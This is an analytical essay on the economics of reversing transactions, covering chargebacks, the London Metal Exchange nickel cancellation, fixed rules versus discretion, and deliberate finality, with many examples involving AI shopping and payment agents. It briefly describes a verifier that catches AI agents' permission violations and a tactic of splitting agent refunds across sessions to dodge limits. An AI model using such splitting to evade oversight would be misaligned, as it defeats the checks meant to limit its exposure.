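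A chargeback costs the shop more than the disputed sum. A survey by Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, puts the full cost at over four dollars per dollar disputed, according to The Green Sheet's *Chargebacks are quietly raising prices for everyone, Chargebacks911 study finds* (2026). Even at four dollars, the 2016 chargeback rate would add only about 26 cents to a $100 purchase. In the same survey, 38% of merchants said these costs influenced their prices, but that doesn't show by how much. Online purchases have higher chargeback rates than purchases in shops, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) found that the fraud rate for remote debit card purchases was still rising in 2023. Agents buy almost entirely online, so the 2016 rate probably understates what chargebacks on their purchases would cost.

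The cost also depends on when the buyer cancels. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) models a shopping agent that can cancel an order before it ships at a cost of one unit, or return the goods afterwards at a cost of ten. At $5 a unit, a 2% reversal rate would add 10 cents to the price if every buyer cancelled before shipping, and $1 if every buyer returned the goods. The model gives the best and worst cases but not the probabilities a seller would need to set a price.

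An average can also hide the harm feared by the merchants Chan and colleagues describe. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms loses 5% of its bookings to late cancellations. If five guests cancel every night, the hotel can overbook slightly and lose little. If nobody cancels for 19 nights and all 100 guests cancel on the twentieth, p is still 5%, but the hotel is empty that night. Agents that share one underlying model could make the same mistake on the same day, which would be closer to the second pattern.

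### The option to cancel a bad deal

The most expensive kind of reversal is one that a person can request after seeing how prices moved. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $30 stock drops suddenly and an investor sells a share for $27. An hour later the price will be either $32 or $24, with equal probability. If the trade is final, the buyer gains $5 or loses $3, for an average gain of $1.

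If the seller can ask for cancellation and the exchange always agrees, the seller will ask only when the price has risen to $32. The buyer then gains nothing if the price rises and loses $3 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $1.50. The seller has received a free option worth $2.50 at the buyer's expense. A buyer who expects this will bid no more than $24, the lower of the two possible later prices, so the right to cancel makes the fall worse. If the exchange granted only one request in five, a buyer who paid $27 would still gain 50 cents on average and might stay in the market.

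This fits what trading firms told regulators after the flash crash, although nobody estimated how much the risk of cancellation lowered the firms' bids. It also explains why exchanges insist on an objective test of price rather than a seller's regret, since every seller regrets selling just before a recovery.

If a sender can reverse a payment without meeting any test, the recipient can lose all of it. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), the Stanford proposal for tokens with a dispute window, describes an earlier design in which a sender could recall a payment within 30 days. A customer could pay for a service and take the money back on day 28, after the work was complete. The Stanford design avoids this by requiring the customer to prove a claim.

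AI agents could make ordinary refund policies more expensive. Few people who book a hotel room for $200 keep checking whether the price has dropped to $180. If the price falls by $20 half the time, and 5% of guests notice and rebook, free cancellation costs the hotel 50 cents per booking. If every guest has an agent that checks hourly and rebooks, it costs $10. Hotels would probably respond with higher prices or fewer refundable rooms, which would hurt guests who only wanted to be able to cancel if they fell ill.

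### What the nickel cancellation did to trust

Heilbron's *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (2024) examines the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades in 2022 and finds that the power to cancel could weaken the exchange group's own care. When members of a clearing house fail, it covers losses first from their deposits, then from some of its own capital, then from other members' money. LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, had put up $22.75 million of its capital. The exchange estimated that without the cancellation, up to 12 of the 45 members could have defaulted, with first-round losses of about $2.6 billion, which would have used up that capital.

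A clearing house that expects to be rescued in this way has less reason to watch its members' bets. One of Heilbron's remedies is to allow mass cancellation only after the clearing house has lost its own money, which works like an insurance deductible. But a deductible of $22.75 million is less than 1% of the projected losses, so it would have to be much larger to change anyone's behaviour.

Heilbron also gives some of the few figures on lost trust. In the quarter after the cancellation, large US banks raised their estimate of LME Clear's probability of default by half a percentage point and lowered their credit ratings of it by two and a half to three notches, both relative to other clearing houses. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the banks had also just learned how close several members were to failing. The figures cannot separate fear of another crisis from anger about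 the cancellation.

Letting the trades stand might have gone badly too, because clearing houses' procedures for sharing out losses remain largely untested, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* (2025). The exchange was also lucky that the sellers were, as Heilbron notes, mostly speculators who could afford to lose a profit. If they had been hedging other risks, the cancellation might have bankrupted them.

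Reversal can also build trust among the people it helps. In a survey by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, half of the scam victims reimbursed by banks said they trusted their bank more.

### Fixed rules or judgment

A fixed rule on reversals lets people work out before they act which requests will be granted, which matters most to those who buy when everyone else is selling. For that reason, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee wanted rules in place before the next flash crash. A fixed rule also requires no trust in an official, and a program can apply it in milliseconds.

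But anyone who knows the cutoff can stay just short of it. If an exchange cancels evening trades at least 10% below a $40 reference price, a bargain hunter who bids $36.01 keeps any shares that careless sellers sell at that price. Splitting a transaction also works. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company whose customer service agent has $1,000 in refunds to issue. The company starts ten sessions and sends $100 through each, so that one large exposure looks like ten small ones.

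Fixed rules also miss violations that their terms don't cover. Hua and colleagues' verifier can check "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like". In tests on three benchmarks, it caught violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after the researchers changed the agents to record permissions and sensitive actions in a standard form. It also raised false alarms in about 7% of cases.

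A person with discretion can see that ten refunds are really one, or that Knight Capital's millions of orders came from a single fault. They can also respond to events that the rule-writers didn't foresee. The strongest argument for discretion is the nickel crisis, when a rule that every genuine trade must stand might have caused a quarter of the clearing house's members to fail.

A right of reversal invites lobbying and suspicion. According to press estimates collected by Heilbron, the London cancellation erased about $1.3 billion in profits and losses. Together with the exchange's other measures, it cut the margin bill of Tsingshan, the Chinese metals group whose bet against nickel was central to the crisis, from about $15 billion to between $4.5 billion and $8 billion. Heilbron also collected a headline about the "Soviet Metal Exchange" and another reporting a claim in court that the exchange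 had acted to "save" Tsingshan. The High Court found no improper purpose. But when officials can consider anything they like, it is very hard for them to prove afterwards what they ignored, even if they decided well.

One compromise is to agree in advance on who will settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts between organisations' agents name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments. It concedes that this works only at human speed. Small transactions would still need a fixed rule, and a size threshold again gives people a reason to split their transactions.

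### Making some actions final on purpose

Some actions are useful only because nobody can take them back. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent looking for an apartment pays a holding deposit, which the tenant forfeits if the application fails. The deposit takes the apartment off the market while the landlord checks references. If agents could recover deposits at will, each could reserve five apartments and cancel four, and landlords would soon stop holding apartments.

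Chan and colleagues make the general point in their discussion of commitment devices, such as escrow payments and contracts that enforce themselves. People often fail to cooperate because neither side can make a promise the other believes. An agent that can bind its user could, for example, pledge money to a shared project on condition that enough others do the same. But if the agent misunderstood its user and pledged money to a project the user dislikes, the device that made the promise believable would also make the mistake permanent.

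In a similar failure described by Bhatia and Neuman, a letting agency's agent demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the application, but the tenant loses the deposit as a result. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the tenant, before it stops, whether to give up the money or the data. They don't ask for the deposit to become refundable.

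Finality also reduces people's need to investigate one another. Suppose a baker owes a miller $500, and the miller owes a farmer the same amount. If the farmer accepts the baker's debt as final payment, the miller drops out, and the farmer needs to monitor only the baker. Kahn and Roberds show in a formal model why such transferable debts work better than chains of credit. If the miller could later reverse the transfer, the farmer would have to keep monitoring both.

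*SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in retail payments, reports that a stablecoin payment becomes technically irreversible almost at once, but that it may be legally unclear whether the payment has settled the debt. An agent that pays a supplier in stablecoins could therefore be unable to recover the money and still face a claim for the invoice.

One of the few estimates of what finality costs comes from large payments between European banks. *Settlement finality as a public good in large-value payment systems* compares Target, a central bank network that settles each payment individually, with Euro1, a private network that settles net sums later. Euro1's method leaves a small risk that one member's failure will disrupt the rest. To remove that risk, its members would have to post enough collateral to add 15 to 42 cents to the cost of each payment. That is negligible for a bank sending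 €10 million, but more than the payment itself when an agent buys a web page for 10 cents.

Even banks have a reason to avoid paying for finality. The study finds that they have an incentive to use the cheaper, riskier network in normal times and move to the safer one when markets are in trouble. Each bank saves a few cents that way, but the safer network has to be ready to handle all of them when they switch.
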